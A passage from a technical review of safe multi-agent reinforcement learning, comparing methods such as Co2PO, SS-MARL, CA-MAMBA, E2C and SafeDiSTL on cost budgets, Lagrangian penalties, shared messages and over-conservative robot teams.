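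Differences in training are a more likely explanation. HAPPO earned more reward than Co2PO without messages, and it used the same actor learning rate. MAPPO-Lagrangian earned twice as much as MAPPO, although their listed settings differ only in the multiplier, which has no effect when cost is always zero. The order of updates may be responsible, because MAPPO-Lagrangian and HAPPO update their agents one after another. Whatever the cause, details unrelated to safety changed reward on this task by more than the gap between Co2PO and MAPPO-Lagrangian.

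Level 1 adds eight hazardous areas of floor. Co2PO's final cost was 78.77, more than three times the budget and well above MAPPO-Lagrangian's 56.30. HAPPO does not use cost in training, but it had both the lowest cost and the highest return. This may be because robots that walk well cross the hazardous areas more quickly, though the preprint does not investigate this.

The level 1 ablations also show no clear benefit from the messages. Removing the blackboard raised both return and cost, while writing to it at every step lowered cost, but not enough to meet the budget. Removing the hazard loss reduced return from 2.59 to 1.98 and lowered cost slightly, to 74.6.

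At level 2, the robots must avoid each other and obstacles as well as the hazardous floor, according to Safety-Gymnasium's *multi goal* documentation. Co2PO had a slightly lower cost than MAPPO-Lagrangian, 71.27 against 76.27, and about the same return. MACPO had the lowest cost, but its return was slightly negative. At both levels, every method exceeded the budget in every evaluation episode (a violation rate of 1.00).

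Despite these failures, penalties might still work on the navigation tasks with a larger step size or longer training. At level 1, MAPPO-Lagrangian finished 31 units over budget. At the step size it used, an excess that large raises the multiplier by only about 0.0003 per update, or 0.06 over 187 updates, so the penalty hardly responded to the violations.

### Figures that disagree

Several of the preprint's tables are inconsistent with one another. A summary table gives Co2PO a mean peak cost of 231 on the velocity tasks, but the peaks in the per-task table are 133, 133, 126 and 154, which average about 137. The two tables also give inconsistent figures for the other methods.

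| Method | Mean peak cost, summary table | Average of the per-task peaks |
|---|---|---|
| MAPPO | 855 | 557 |
| HAPPO | 792 | 621 |
| MACPO | 79 | 7.5 |
| MAPPO-Lagrangian | 2 | 3.5 |
| Co2PO | 231 | 137 |

The two tables might combine the three runs differently. One could average the runs at each checkpoint and then take the peak, while the other could average each run's own peak, which can never give a lower result. This could explain why the summary figures are higher for four methods, but not why MAPPO-Lagrangian's is lower. In both tables, Co2PO's peak cost was more than five times the budget, while MAPPO-Lagrangian's was far below it.

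The look-ahead length used for the main results is also uncertain. The settings list $H = 8$, but the average final return and cost in the main results match those for $H = 3$ almost exactly, at about 1,621 and 12.30. But in the look-ahead table, the team with $H = 3$ met the budget on four of the seven tasks, compared with five in the main results. If the main results come from $H = 3$, the listed settings would have given a lower cost and slightly more reward, so the error does not make Co2PO look better. It is still unclear which version the ablations should be compared with.

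As of October 2026, Patel and Truong do not appear to have published a revision that corrects these figures, and no independent replication or published reply has been found. Shmueli and Shperberg use three of the same four velocity tasks but do not compare their system with Co2PO.

### Exploration and conservatism

Over the first million steps, Co2PO's average return on the velocity tasks was 1,221, compared with 881 for MAPPO-Lagrangian and 622 for MACPO. Patel and Truong attribute this faster learning to Co2PO's tolerance of some violations early on.

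Early return includes checkpoints that exceed the cost budget. On these tasks a faster robot earns more reward, but above the speed limit it also incurs more cost. High early return and high peak cost may therefore both result from the robot learning to run fast before it learns to obey the limit.

HAPPO, which uses neither messages nor a penalty, had an early return of 1,124, so most of Co2PO's lead over MAPPO-Lagrangian can be achieved without messages. The ablation table doesn't report early return for the version without a blackboard, so it doesn't show how much the messages added. The results show that Co2PO learned quickly while violating the limit more, but not that its messages made exploration safer.

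The evidence on conservatism is more favourable to Co2PO. MAPPO-Lagrangian finished using 4 to 9 per cent of its budget, and Co2PO 35 to 61 per cent. On the two-agent cheetah, most of Co2PO's extra reward must have come from running better within the speed limit rather than from speeding more often. The finished Co2PO team earned 136 more reward per episode than MAPPO-Lagrangian and exceeded the limit on about 14 more steps. To account for the whole difference, each of those extra steps would have to earn about 11.5, six times MAPPO-Lagrangian's average per step. Even unconstrained MAPPO, which was speeding for two-thirds of the episode, averaged only 3.1 per step.

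This does not prove that MAPPO-Lagrangian was too cautious, because it may have learned to run more slowly for other reasons. *Safety-Gymnasium*, the benchmark's own paper, reports returns of 2,423 and 2,171 for MAPPO-Lagrangian on the two- and four-agent ants, both at zero cost. Co2PO's returns were 1,418 and 1,468. MAPPO-Lagrangian also exceeded Co2PO's returns in Shmueli and Shperberg's 10-million-step runs, reaching 1,580 and 1,866.

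These experiments used different settings from Co2PO's, so the results are not directly comparable. But they show that agents can earn much more on the ant without communicating, while staying well within the budget, so slow learning explains much of MAPPO-Lagrangian's shortfall there better than excess caution does. On the cheetah tasks, MAPPO-Lagrangian scored 1,751 and 1,439 in the benchmark, both below Co2PO's scores, so the case that Co2PO reduced conservatism is stronger.

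Patel and Truong acknowledge that Co2PO's violations during training may be unacceptable in some real systems. If a team can train entirely in simulation, a peak of 137 or 231 harms nobody, and the 7 per cent gain in feasible return may be worth having. If the team has to train on physical machines, MAPPO-Lagrangian's lower peak of 2 to 4 would usually matter more than that gain.

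## SS-MARL and CA-MAMBA, which share observations and past actions

Co2PO's teams earned less reward without the blackboard, but that test did not show whether this was because agents stopped sharing their plans or because they stopped describing their situations. In SS-MARL and CA-MAMBA, agents never announce their next action. SS-MARL's agents share their observations, and CA-MAMBA's share their last action and a summary of their beliefs. Their results help to show how well a team can perform without sharing plans.

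### What neighbours learn from one another in SS-MARL

*Scalable Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent System* (Du, Gou and Cai, 2025) represents agents, obstacles and goals as vertices in a graph. Each agent has incoming edges from its own goal and from the obstacles and other agents within its perception range. Agents close enough to communicate have edges in both directions. Each edge contains the difference in position and velocity between the two vertices it connects.

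A neural network then passes messages along the edges. For an edge from vertex $i$ to vertex $j$, it computes a message and uses it to update $j$'s vector:

$$m_{ij} = f(v_i, e_{ij}, v_j), \qquad v_j \leftarrow \sum_i w_{ij}\, g(m_{ij}).$$

The vectors $v_i$ and $v_j$ describe the two vertices, $e_{ij}$ is the edge's data, and $f$ and $g$ are small networks. Another network sets the weights $w_{ij}$, which sum to 1 over all edges into $j$, so a robot about to cross an agent's path can count for more than a distant wall.

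The network repeats this step several times. After one round, an agent's vector covers its own surroundings. After two, it also covers its neighbours' surroundings, so a robot at a blind corner can learn about a partner that only one of its neighbours can see.

The second round can also pass on where a neighbour is heading, because the neighbour's vector already includes the direction of its goal. This comes close to sharing an intention. At the doorway, a robot needs to pass only if its goal is on the far side. The silent robots lacked this private information about each other. If both robots know both goals and positions, a shared rule such as "the robot nearer the door goes first" lets each work out what the other will do without an announcement.

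Training would still have to find such a rule, and the robots would need another way to settle a tie. The other robots also can't tell from a robot's goal which of two aisles it will take to get there, so an announced route could still prevent a collision.

### Several limits at once

SS-MARL trains its agents with constrained updates like MACPO's, one agent at a time, but allows each agent several cost limits. If an update breaks one or more of them, a recovery step lowers a weighted sum of the costs that are over their limits. When $P_j$ is the amount by which cost $j$ exceeds its limit, its weight is

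$$\beta_j = \frac{\exp(P_j)}{\sum_{q:\,P_q>0}\exp(P_q)}.$$

If an agent is 1 unit over its collision limit and 3 units over an energy limit, collisions get 12 per cent of the weight and energy gets 88 per cent. The weights depend heavily on the units. If both costs were measured in units a tenth the size, the excesses would be 10 and 30, and collisions would get almost no weight. A cost just inside its limit gets no weight, so recovering from one violation can cause another.

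The practical version also has MACPO's weakness with joint violations, because its cost estimate leaves out the other agents' policy changes.

### Results and transfer to larger teams

In the main task, each agent has to reach its own goal without colliding with anything, and collisions between agents count as cost. Du and colleagues first trained two agents among two obstacles in 100-step episodes, limiting each agent's cost to either 1 or 6 per episode. Average cost settled around 0.01 and 0.06 per step, which matches the two limits. The agents with the stricter limit took noticeably longer routes.

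These agents therefore used their budgets, which suggests they were not overly conservative. But a limit of 1 allows each agent about one collision per episode, which would be far too many for most physical robots.

The main comparison tested SS-MARL against three baselines with teams of three, six and nine agents. InforMARL also uses a graph network but penalizes collisions in the reward instead of using constrained updates. RMACPO, a version of MACPO with memory, has constrained updates but no graph, and RMAPPO has neither. Du and colleagues conclude that SS-MARL balances task performance and safety better than the baselines. If so, neither the graph nor the constrained updates alone would have been enough to achieve that balance. Agents don't share planned actions in any of the baselines, so the comparison can't show whether sharing them would have improved safety further.

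The graph network also lets a policy trained on a small team run on a larger one, because the length of an agent's vector doesn't depend on the number of neighbours. Du and colleagues trained with three agents and tested with up to 96, without retraining. They report that SS-MARL scaled much better than the other methods. They also tested it on formation and line-up tasks and on small vehicles.

Transfer works best when each agent's surroundings in a large team resemble those in a small one. In a denser crowd, attention is spread over more neighbours, so if all are scored equally, each gets half the weight when there are two and a tenth when there are ten. For one dangerous neighbour among ten to keep half the weight, its score must be about 2.2 higher than the others'. A policy trained with only two neighbours may not have learned to produce this difference.

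A larger fleet has more accidents even if each agent stays equally safe. If every agent independently has a 1 per cent chance of a collision in an episode, about 3 per cent of episodes with three agents include a collision, compared with 62 per cent of episodes with 96 agents.

### The same information with different training

In their tests of Def-MARL, Zhang and colleagues rebuilt MAPPO-Lagrangian with the same graph network that Def-MARL and InforMARL use, so agents in all three had the same kind of access to their neighbours' states. The teams trained with penalties still did worse overall than Def-MARL, so better information did not solve the problem of choosing how heavily to penalise safety violations.

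*Safe and Scalable Multi-Drone Payload Transport via CBF-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes a similar controlled comparison with drones that carry a load together, again giving MAPPO-Lagrangian a graph network. The evaluation used 25 random scenarios for each team size from three to six drones, and 25 for teams of eight. After the comparison, the researchers chose DGPPO, which trains the drones to stay within a learned safety boundary. However, two of the three MAPPO-Lagrangian versions used a multiplier step size of $10^{-7}$, so small that the penalty was almost fixed.

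Other work tries to make the shared messages more informative. Calzolari, Sumathy and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Heterogeneous Multi-Agent RL with Communication Regularization for Coordinated Target Acquisition*, trained two aerial robots and one ground robot to find targets. They gave each robot $i$ a bonus at every step for sending a message unlike the others':

$$0.1\sum_{j\ne i}\big(1-\cos^2(c_i, c_j)\big),$$

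where $c_i$ is its message, a vector of 16 numbers. The team with this bonus earned the highest training reward, but that reward included the bonus. With three robots, the bonus can reach 20 per robot over 100 steps, twice the reward for reaching a target. Random messages would already earn about 94 per cent of it, because random vectors of this length are nearly at right angles.

The experiment offers no evidence that more varied messages prevent collisions. Calzolari and colleagues don't report collision counts, and a safety filter scales down actions it predicts could cause a collision.

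### How CA-MAMBA learns from imagined episodes

CA-MAMBA, the system that Shmueli and Shperberg introduced in October 2026, does most of its learning in a world model, a simulator that the program learns from experience. Training repeats four steps:

1. The agents complete an episode in the real environment, and the program stores it.
2. The world model trains on stored episodes. It learns to predict how each agent's situation will change, what reward the team will receive and what cost each agent will incur.
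3. Starting from situations in the stored episodes, the model generates short imagined sequences, with reward and cost for 14 steps. The agents' shared policy network learns from these sequences.
4. The program compares the cost of the latest real episode with the budget and adjusts the multiplier.

After each real episode, the program makes 60 updates to the model and generates four new batches of imagined experience. (In the experiments, the "real" environment is itself a simulator, but one that the program did not learn.)

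Each agent keeps a latent state, a compressed summary of its history. One part, $h_t^i$, accumulates the past, and the other, $z_t^i$, represents what the past alone doesn't determine. At each step the agent receives

$$m_t^i = g\big(a_{t-1}^j,\; z_{t-1}^j \;\text{ for every agent } j \text{ it attends to}\big),$$

which combines its teammates' previous actions with part of their latent states. It uses this message to update its own latent state and then acts.

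The information is therefore one step old. If robot 1 starts to turn at step 40, robot 2 can learn of it at step 41. That is soon enough if their paths cross at step 43, but too late if both robots enter a doorway at step 40. Because the agents share one policy network, a teammate's latent state may also give a good idea of that teammate's next action. But the policy samples its actions at random, so the receiver can't be certain of it.

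The program rescales the reward and cost advantages so that they vary by the same amount. A multiplier of 1 therefore gives cost and reward equal weight in the policy update, which the paper calls parity.

### How much experience imagination saves

The StarCraft tests used 24 combinations of a battle map and a casualty limit. After 100,000 steps in the real environment, CA-MAMBA had a lower cost than both MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian on 23 of them and a higher win rate on 22. But at that point each baseline still had no wins on 22 of the 24, so the comparison is with baselines that had barely begun to learn the task.

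CA-MAMBA learned much faster than MAPPO-Lagrangian, but MAPPO-Lagrangian usually produced a better team in the end. On the median combination, MAPPO-Lagrangian needed between 10 and 20 times as many interactions to match CA-MAMBA's cost and win rate. With 50 times as many, it did better on both measures in 18 of the 24 combinations.

The gain was similar on three of the velocity tasks. After a million interactions with a cost budget of 25, CA-MAMBA earned between 2.8 and 12 times as much reward as the baselines and kept its mean cost within budget on all three. The baselines had almost no cost because their robots could hardly move yet.

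CA-MAMBA needs fewer interactions, but it doesn't save computing time. On a StarCraft battle between two groups of eight soldiers, it took 16.3 hours to process 100,000 interactions, while MAPPO-Lagrangian processed a million in 6.3 hours. Learning from imagined interactions is useful when real ones are expensive or dangerous. If a fast simulator is available, a simpler method such as MAPPO-Lagrangian may finish sooner.

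A second StarCraft cost, which the team incurs whenever two moving units get too close to each other, is closer to a joint violation. With the cost limit set to zero, CA-MAMBA after 100,000 interactions won more often than MACPO after a million on nine of ten maps. But its cost was lower than MACPO's on only four maps and higher on five. MACPO won no battles on seven maps, so its units may have kept apart partly because they fought badly. The results don't clearly show that sharing past actions helps units avoid one another.

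### Why imagined cost falls short of real cost

A policy that looks safe in the world model may be unsafe in reality. Shmueli and Shperberg prove that the difference between real and imagined cost over $H$ steps is exactly

$$J_C - \hat{J}_C = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\gamma^t\big(B_c(t) + \gamma B_V(t)\big).$$

$B_c$ is the average error in the predicted cost of the current step. $B_V$ is the error in future cost caused by predicting the wrong next situation. If the model assigns the correct cost to a crash but wrongly predicts that the robots will pass each other, $B_c$ is zero and $B_V$ is large.

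The model underestimated the cost in 17 of the 18 runs where the gap could be measured. In the eight-against-eight battle, the imagined cost over 14 steps averaged 0.73 and the real cost 1.08, a shortfall of 33 per cent. On the two-agent cheetah, the shortfall was 35 per cent, although it ranged from 4 to 68 per cent across three runs. The direct error in predicted cost was very small in both cases. In the battle, the model also consistently underestimated the cost that would follow the next situation, which points to the second kind of error.

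Part of the error could arise because the model draws each agent's next state independently, given the current situation and actions. For example, two robots might brake towards each other on a floor that has a 50 per cent chance of being wet. Both skid if it is wet, neither skids if it is dry, and they collide only when both skid. The real collision rate is 50 per cent, but a model that draws each skid separately predicts 25 per cent, even if it is exactly right about how often each robot skids. Independent policies have the same limitation, but here it affects the prediction of danger. The experiments don't measure how much it contributed to the shortfall.

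The theorem can also turn a bound on the model's errors into a safety margin. With the settings in the paper, the margin is

$$13.1\,\epsilon_c + 83.2\,c_{\max}\,\epsilon_P,$$

where $\epsilon_c$ bounds the error in predicted cost, $c_{\max}$ is the range of possible costs per step, and $\epsilon_P$ bounds the error in the predicted next state on a scale from 0 to 1. Once $\epsilon_P$ exceeds 0.16, the margin is larger than any gap that could occur. The best available upper estimate for a single agent on the cheetah was 0.73, so the margin is useless in practice.

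For this reason, CA-MAMBA sets its multiplier from real cost. If imagined cost were 35 per cent too low over a whole episode, a team that seemed to meet a budget of 25 would incur a real cost of about 38. When Shmueli and Shperberg set the multiplier from imagined cost on the cheetah, real cost averaged 87 and only one of three runs finished within the budget. When they set it from real cost, the average was 16.6.

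Real cost can't correct a model that fails to predict a danger. In the paper's example, a safe action earns no reward, while an unsafe one earns a reward of 1 and incurs a cost of 1. If the model predicts no cost for either, the policy keeps choosing the unsafe action. The multiplier rises without limit but has no effect, because the difference in predicted cost is zero. Rare joint violations could cause this problem, because the model needs examples of a violation before it can predict the cost. Shmueli and Shperberg did not measure how often the model correctly predicts the loss of a unit in StarCraft.

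### Less exploration in reality, but not safer exploration

Agents can try dangerous behaviour in imagination without harming anyone. But they still have to run the resulting policy in the real environment to collect new episodes, and nothing checks their actions before they take them.

On the two-agent ant, CA-MAMBA accumulated a total cost of about 23,000 over one million interactions. MACPO accumulated about 93,000 over ten million, and its final reward was less than half of CA-MAMBA's. By this measure, learning in imagination caused much less harm during training.

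Over the first million interactions, MACPO incurred less cost than CA-MAMBA and almost never exceeded the budget of 25. CA-MAMBA's episodes exceeded it by a total of about 14,500. Most of this excess came between 600,000 and 900,000 interactions, after the robot had learned to run fast and while the multiplier was still rising from zero. CA-MAMBA's mean cost was 83 at 800,000 interactions.

CA-MAMBA's cost averaged about 23 per episode over all of training. That is within the team's budget, so a designer who looked only at the average would miss a long period of violations. Shmueli and Shperberg state that their results do not show safer learning. They also did not measure the total excess in StarCraft, where a lost unit cannot be recovered.

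### Acting without messages

To test how much agents depended on their messages, Shmueli and Shperberg trained additional teams that acted without messages in every real episode. The world model still used messages when learning and generating imagined experience. The table shows means and standard deviations over three runs after a million interactions, with a budget of 25.

| Task | Reward with messages | Reward without | Cost with messages | Cost without |
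|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah, 2 agents | 2,527 ± 229 | 982 ± 1,303 | 16.6 ± 2.0 | 64.4 ± 103.8 |
| Ant, 2 agents | 1,836 ± 678 | 1,491 ± 80 | 17.4 ± 15.1 | 19.4 ± 30.3 |
| Ant, 4 agents | 1,574 ± 304 | 1,657 ± 162 | 0.5 ± 0.8 | 0.5 ± 0.9 |

Without messages, the cheetah lost 61 per cent of its reward, and the gap was large at every checkpoint from 500,000 interactions onwards. The two-agent ant lost 19 per cent, which is within the variation between runs, and the four-agent ant lost nothing.

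The rise in the cheetah's cost is much less certain. The three runs had a mean cost of 64.4 and a standard deviation of 103.8. Since cost can't be negative, one run must have had a cost of about 184 and the other two costs below 10. At 900,000 interactions, mean cost was slightly lower without messages than with them.

On the two-agent ant with a much stricter limit of 0.2, acting without messages reduced cost from 24.3 to 0.9 and reward from 2,268 to 1,192. Messages helped the ant run faster, which took it further over the speed limit. Better coordination can therefore raise cost when the reward favours risky behaviour and the multiplier is too low. Shmueli and Shperberg conclude that messages seem to matter for reward on the cheetah but have no consistent effect on cost.

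The test may also exaggerate the value of the messages. The policy learned from imagined experience that included them, so performance could fall because its inputs changed, even if a team trained without messages from the start would do well. Shmueli and Shperberg acknowledge this and leave the end-to-end comparison for later work. They removed messages only on the velocity tasks, so the effect on the StarCraft crowding cost is untested, though knowing another unit's next move should matter more there.

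On the velocity tasks, at least, teams do not seem to need announced plans to perform well. Co2PO's agents announce their plans, but CA-MAMBA's reward after 1 million interactions was higher on all three tasks than Co2PO's feasible return after 3 million. CA-MAMBA's mean costs were also within the budget, and its ants got more reward than Co2PO's even without messages. However, the two papers measured reward differently, and CA-MAMBA's advantage probably comes mostly from its world model.

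### What different prices did to caution

The clearest evidence on excess caution comes from tests in which Shmueli and Shperberg changed only the weight on cost. The first set of tests used the eight-against-eight StarCraft battle with a casualty limit of zero. The table gives means over three runs after 100,000 interactions.

| Multiplier | Cost | Battles won |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 0 | 5.28 | 63% |
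| Set from imagined cost (reached 0.22) | 2.49 | 95% |
| Set from real cost (reached 0.54) | 2.05 | 95% |
| Fixed at 1 | 1.75 | 97% |
| Fixed at 5 | 8.00 | 0% |
| PID control (reached 8.28) | 8.00 | 0% |

Raising the penalty weight on cost from 0 to 1 made the team both safer and more successful, because keeping soldiers alive left more of them to fight.

The agents that avoided combat at a price of 5 did not become safer, because the environment adds cost for every surviving soldier if enemies remain at the end. Excess caution usually reduces cost, but this team ran out of time and incurred the maximum cost of 8.

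Shmueli and Shperberg attribute the failure to a high multiplier applied before the model has learned the task. Early in training, agents that fight lose soldiers and rarely win, so avoiding combat looks better. PID control had the same problem because its proportional term responded immediately to a cost of 8, pushing the multiplier above 8 within 600 interactions. The PID settings came from the simulated robots, where they had not caused such a collapse.

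The cheetah task is a better test of conservatism because its reward conflicts with its cost. With the learned multiplier and a budget of 25, the team's reward was 2,527 at a cost of 16.6. Two sets of runs with the multiplier fixed at 1 had costs of 2.7 and 1.2, but their rewards were 10 and 25 per cent lower, so they lost reward by being safer than the budget required. When the learned multiplier adjusted ten times as fast, cost fell to zero and reward fell by 55 per cent to 1,149.

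With a stricter limit of 5, the same fixed multiplier did not make the agents too cautious. All six runs stayed within the limit and earned about as much reward as the team with the learned multiplier, whose cost averaged 18.2. The agents exchanged the same kind of messages in all these runs, so the differences in caution came from the multiplier.

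## Exploration bonuses, individual cost shares, coordination graphs and shields as alternatives to intent messages

Shmueli and Shperberg's tests of different multipliers suggest that excess caution can have causes that messages do not address. Exploration bonuses change what agents explore, individual cost shares change how training divides the blame for a violation, coordination graphs change how agents choose a joint action, and shields change which actions they may carry out. If one of these methods removes a failure without messages, the failure probably did not come from agents' ignorance of one another's plans.

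### E2C and the reward for new observations

A penalty can drive agents away from a risky area before they have found a safe way through it. Aydeniz, Marchesini and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Multiagent Coordination via Entropic Exploration*, propose E2C, which pays agents extra reward for varied observations. The aim is to raise the entropy of what each agent observes,

$$H = -\sum_{o} p(o)\log p(o),$$

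where $p(o)$ is the share of its time that the agent spends with observation $o$. A robot that always sees the same wall has an entropy of 0. One that divides its time equally among eight views has an entropy of $\log 8$, or about 2.1.

E2C gives agents a bonus for novel observations instead of calculating this sum directly. In tasks with few distinct observations, the bonus is $1/n$ the $n$th time an agent has the same observation in an episode. A robot that stands still for ten steps receives about 2.9 in total, while one that has ten different observations receives 10. Detailed observations almost never repeat exactly, so for those the bonus is $\log(D+1)$, where $D$ is the distance from the new observation to its fifth or tenth closest match among the earlier ones.

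A bonus for policy entropy would instead reward random actions, which cause collisions at a doorway. A robot that follows a fixed route through ten rooms makes varied observations without acting randomly.

E2C gives the same bonus for safe and dangerous observations, so a robot may receive as much for its first collision as for its first view of an empty aisle. It also gives the bonus whether or not the team is within its cost limit. Safety still depends on the Lagrange multiplier being large enough to outweigh the bonus.

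### One limit for the team or one for each agent

Aydeniz and colleagues also compare two ways of setting the cost limit. With individual constraints, each agent has its own limit and multiplier and estimates future cost from local information. With a team constraint, the agents share one limit on their joint cost and one multiplier, and the cost estimate uses all the agents' information.

Suppose four robots have either a shared cost limit of 20 or individual limits of 5 each. One robot works at a busy crossing and incurs a cost of 8, while the others incur 2 each. The total of 14 is well within the team limit, but the busy robot is over its individual limit, so its multiplier rises and it slows down. If the team cost is the sum of the individual costs, any team that meets all four individual limits also meets the team limit, but the reverse is not true. Individual limits can therefore make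 a team more conservative than the team limit requires, because a robot in a busy area can't use the allowance that other robots leave unused.

A team limit has its own drawback. If one robot causes a violation, the shared multiplier raises the price of cost for all four.

### What the exploration bonus achieved

The largest tests used simulated rovers that had to observe points of interest together. In most of these tests, three or four rovers had to reach the same point at once, and a collision between rovers counted as a cost. With 6 to 10 rovers and ten training runs per method, E2C earned about as much reward as unconstrained MAPPO at roughly half the cost.

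This is the source of the reported reduction in unsafe behaviour of "up to 50%". That figure is relative to a team with no safety limit, so a penalty alone might have achieved much of the reduction. The team limits were also loose, between 20 and 75 in episodes of at most 80 steps. Team limits led to better performance than individual ones as the number of rovers grew.

A smaller test shows the bonus's effect more clearly. Aydeniz and colleagues trained six rovers under individual limits and a Lagrangian penalty, both with and without the bonus. When two rovers had to meet at each point and the limit was 2, the team without the bonus had a slightly lower cost but did much worse at the task. A third version with policy entropy did worst, and its multipliers grew without bound because it never met the limit.

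The penalised teams without the bonus also failed at two simpler tasks, reaching a landmark and catching a faster opponent. They explored so little early in training that they learned to stand still to avoid collisions. E2C's agents learned both tasks with low constraint costs, and the choice between individual and shared limits made no significant difference in these tasks.

In these tasks, agents overcame excess caution without communicating. The exploration bonus helps them find safe behaviour that their observations already allow, but it gives a robot no information about which way a hidden partner will turn.

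### How SafeDiSTL divides the blame

When agents try the right behaviour but training penalises the wrong agent for a crash, the problem is not a lack of exploration. SafeDiSTL addresses this in the payload task, where one of three robots has to push sideways to clear an obstacle while the other two keep pushing forward.

To see how the deadlock arises, suppose pushing forward gives each robot a reward advantage of 0.2, the payload hits the obstacle at a cost of 0.3, and the multiplier is 1. For simplicity, treat the cost charged to a robot as its cost advantage. With equal blame, each robot is charged the full 0.3, so its combined advantage is $0.2 - 0.3 = -0.1$. All three robots therefore learn to push forward less, and the payload stalls.

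SafeDiSTL instead charges each robot according to its influence on the payload's clearance. Let $\rho$ be the safety margin over the episode, which is negative if the payload touches an obstacle. The influence of agent $i$ at time $t$ and its share of the new cost $\Delta c_t$ are

$$z_{i,t} = \left\lVert \frac{\partial(-\rho)}{\partial a_{i,t}} \right\rVert, \qquad c_{i,t} = N\,\Delta c_t\,\frac{z_{i,t}}{\sum_j z_{j,t}},$$

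where $N$ is the number of agents. If the robot nearest the obstacle has an influence of 0.8 and the others 0.1 each, the result is as follows.

| | Nearest robot | Second robot | Third robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost with equal blame | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Combined advantage | −0.10 | −0.10 | −0.10 |
| Cost with SafeDiSTL | 0.72 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Combined advantage | −0.52 | +0.11 | +0.11 |

The nearest robot now has a strong incentive to try something else, while the other two keep pushing. The three shares still average 0.30, and the multiplier still depends on the undivided team cost, so the method redistributes the penalty among the robots without changing its total.

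The formula measures the size of a robot's influence but not its direction. A robot that is already pushing the payload away from the obstacle may have the greatest influence and therefore be assigned the largest share of the cost. It may still learn to keep pushing, because in episodes where it pushes harder, the violation is smaller and so is the cost it is assigned. But the robot has to learn which way to push from these differences between episodes.

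### The need for differentiable dynamics

To calculate the influence, the program differentiates through the simulator to find how a small change in one robot's force would alter the payload's later path. The simulator must therefore supply the derivative of each state with respect to the previous state and actions. Contact makes this difficult because a robot's effect on the payload jumps from zero when the two touch. Zheng and colleagues avoid this jump by using a simulator with smoothed contact forces.

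Without derivatives, one could change each force component slightly and rerun the simulation. With three robots and two force components each, that would take six extra runs for every step at which the cost rises. Either way, the method needs a simulator only for training. After training, the robots act on their own observations and send no messages about their plans.

### Results in transport, navigation and traffic

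An episode of the transport task is a safe success if the payload reaches the goal without touching an obstacle. The table gives the percentage of episodes that were safe successes, averaged over six training runs. For each number of obstacles, the equal-blame row shows the best result from four versions.

| Method | 1 obstacle | 2 obstacles | 3 obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDiSTL | 35.6 | 16.2 | 3.5 |
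| MAPPO-Lagrangian | 7.0 | 4.5 | 2.2 |
| Unconstrained MAPPO | 8.8 | 2.5 | 1.0 |
| Equal blame | 5.6 | 4.1 | 0.6 |

SafeDiSTL's rate was 5.1, 3.6 and 1.6 times MAPPO-Lagrangian's. With three obstacles, the difference was no larger than the variation between training runs, and SafeDiSTL still failed in more than 96 per cent of episodes.

The equal-blame versions test the idea better than MAPPO-Lagrangian, which also used a different cost calculation and trained a separate network for each robot. In one of these versions, the payload stayed clear of a single obstacle in 74.4 per cent of episodes but reached the goal in only 0.5 per cent, as the deadlock explanation predicts. SafeDiSTL's robots had the same observations, including one another's positions and velocities, but delivered the payload in 42.2 per cent of episodes, so most of the caution came from how training divided the blame.

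In the navigation task, four agents had to pass through two gaps and reach a destination without breaking their communication network. The longest link needed to keep all four connected could not exceed 3.325 metres. SafeDiSTL succeeded safely in 43.9 per cent of episodes and MAPPO-Lagrangian in 32.8 per cent. SafeDiSTL's agents reached the destination more often (71.9 per cent against 53.0) but stayed connected slightly less often (54.7 per cent against 56.6). No equal-blame version succeeded safely in more than 12.0 per cent of episodes.

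In the traffic results, however, SafeDiSTL's advantage probably comes more from how it measures cost than from how it divides blame. SafeDiSTL completed 50 to 68 per cent more trips than the two constrained baselines. It reached 71.4 per cent of the unconstrained team's trips, but a version that divided blame equally reached 78.6 per cent and also kept congestion very low. When this equal-blame version counted a cost for every step over the limit instead of only for new peaks, its trips fell to 38.8 per cent. The six districts all feed the same centre, so their true shares of the blame may not differ much.

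### Coordination graphs and choosing actions in pairs

Even with correct blame, agents that choose independently can still pick actions that clash. Amaya-Corredor, Calvo-Fullana and Jonsson (2026), in *Coordination Graphs for Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, let agents choose together. Their method, CG-CMARL, treats the team as a set of pairs and learns two functions for each pair $R$. One estimates future task reward for every combination of the two agents' actions, and the other estimates future cost, written here as a negative number. The team then looks for the joint action that maximises

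$$\sum_R \big[Q_{\text{reward},R}(s^R,a^R) + \lambda\,Q_{\text{cost},R}(s^R,a^R)\big].$$

With ten agents and 25 actions each, there are about $9.5 \times 10^{13}$ joint actions, too many to compare one by one. But there are only 45 pairs of agents, with 625 joint actions per pair. All pairs use the same neural network, so the number of networks to train does not grow with the team.

The agents search for the best joint action with an algorithm called Max-Sum. For each of its possible actions, an agent receives the best total value that the pair could achieve if it took that action:

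$$M_{R\to i}(a^i) = \max_{a^k}\big[Q_R(a^i,a^k) + M_{k\to R}(a^k)\big],$$

where $Q_R$ is the pair's combined value and $M_{k\to R}$ adds up what the partner $k$ has received from its other pairs. After several rounds, each agent takes the action with the highest total.

Suppose robots 1 and 2 both need a doorway. Their pair value is 1 if exactly one enters, 0 if neither does, and −1 if both do. On these values alone, each robot's best total is 1 whether it enters or waits, so both might enter. Now suppose robot 3 is following close behind robot 2 and will hit it if it waits. The pair value for robots 2 and 3 is −2 in that case and 0 if robot 2 enters. Robot 2 passes these values to robot 1. Robot 1's best totals become −1 for entering and 1 for waiting, so it waits. Robot 2's are 1 for entering and −1 for waiting, so it enters.

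This choice requires messages, and more of them than an announcement would. If each of the 45 pairs in a team of ten agents exchanged messages in both directions for ten rounds, the team would send 900 messages per time step, each containing 25 numbers. At 20 milliseconds a round, the agents would need 200 milliseconds to choose. Amaya-Corredor and colleagues call execution fully decentralised because no central controller sees the whole state, but the method still fails if the agents can't communicate. The agents could do without messages if each one observed the whole team and ran the entire calculation itself.

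A Max-Sum message gives the value of each possible action, whereas an intent message gives the action the sender plans to take. Agents commit to actions only after the exchange ends, so none acts on a plan that another has since dropped. However, with three or more agents, the pairs form loops, and a value can travel back to its sender and be counted again. Amaya-Corredor and colleagues dampen the messages to help them converge, but the result may not be the best joint action.

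### Choosing the price of cost after training

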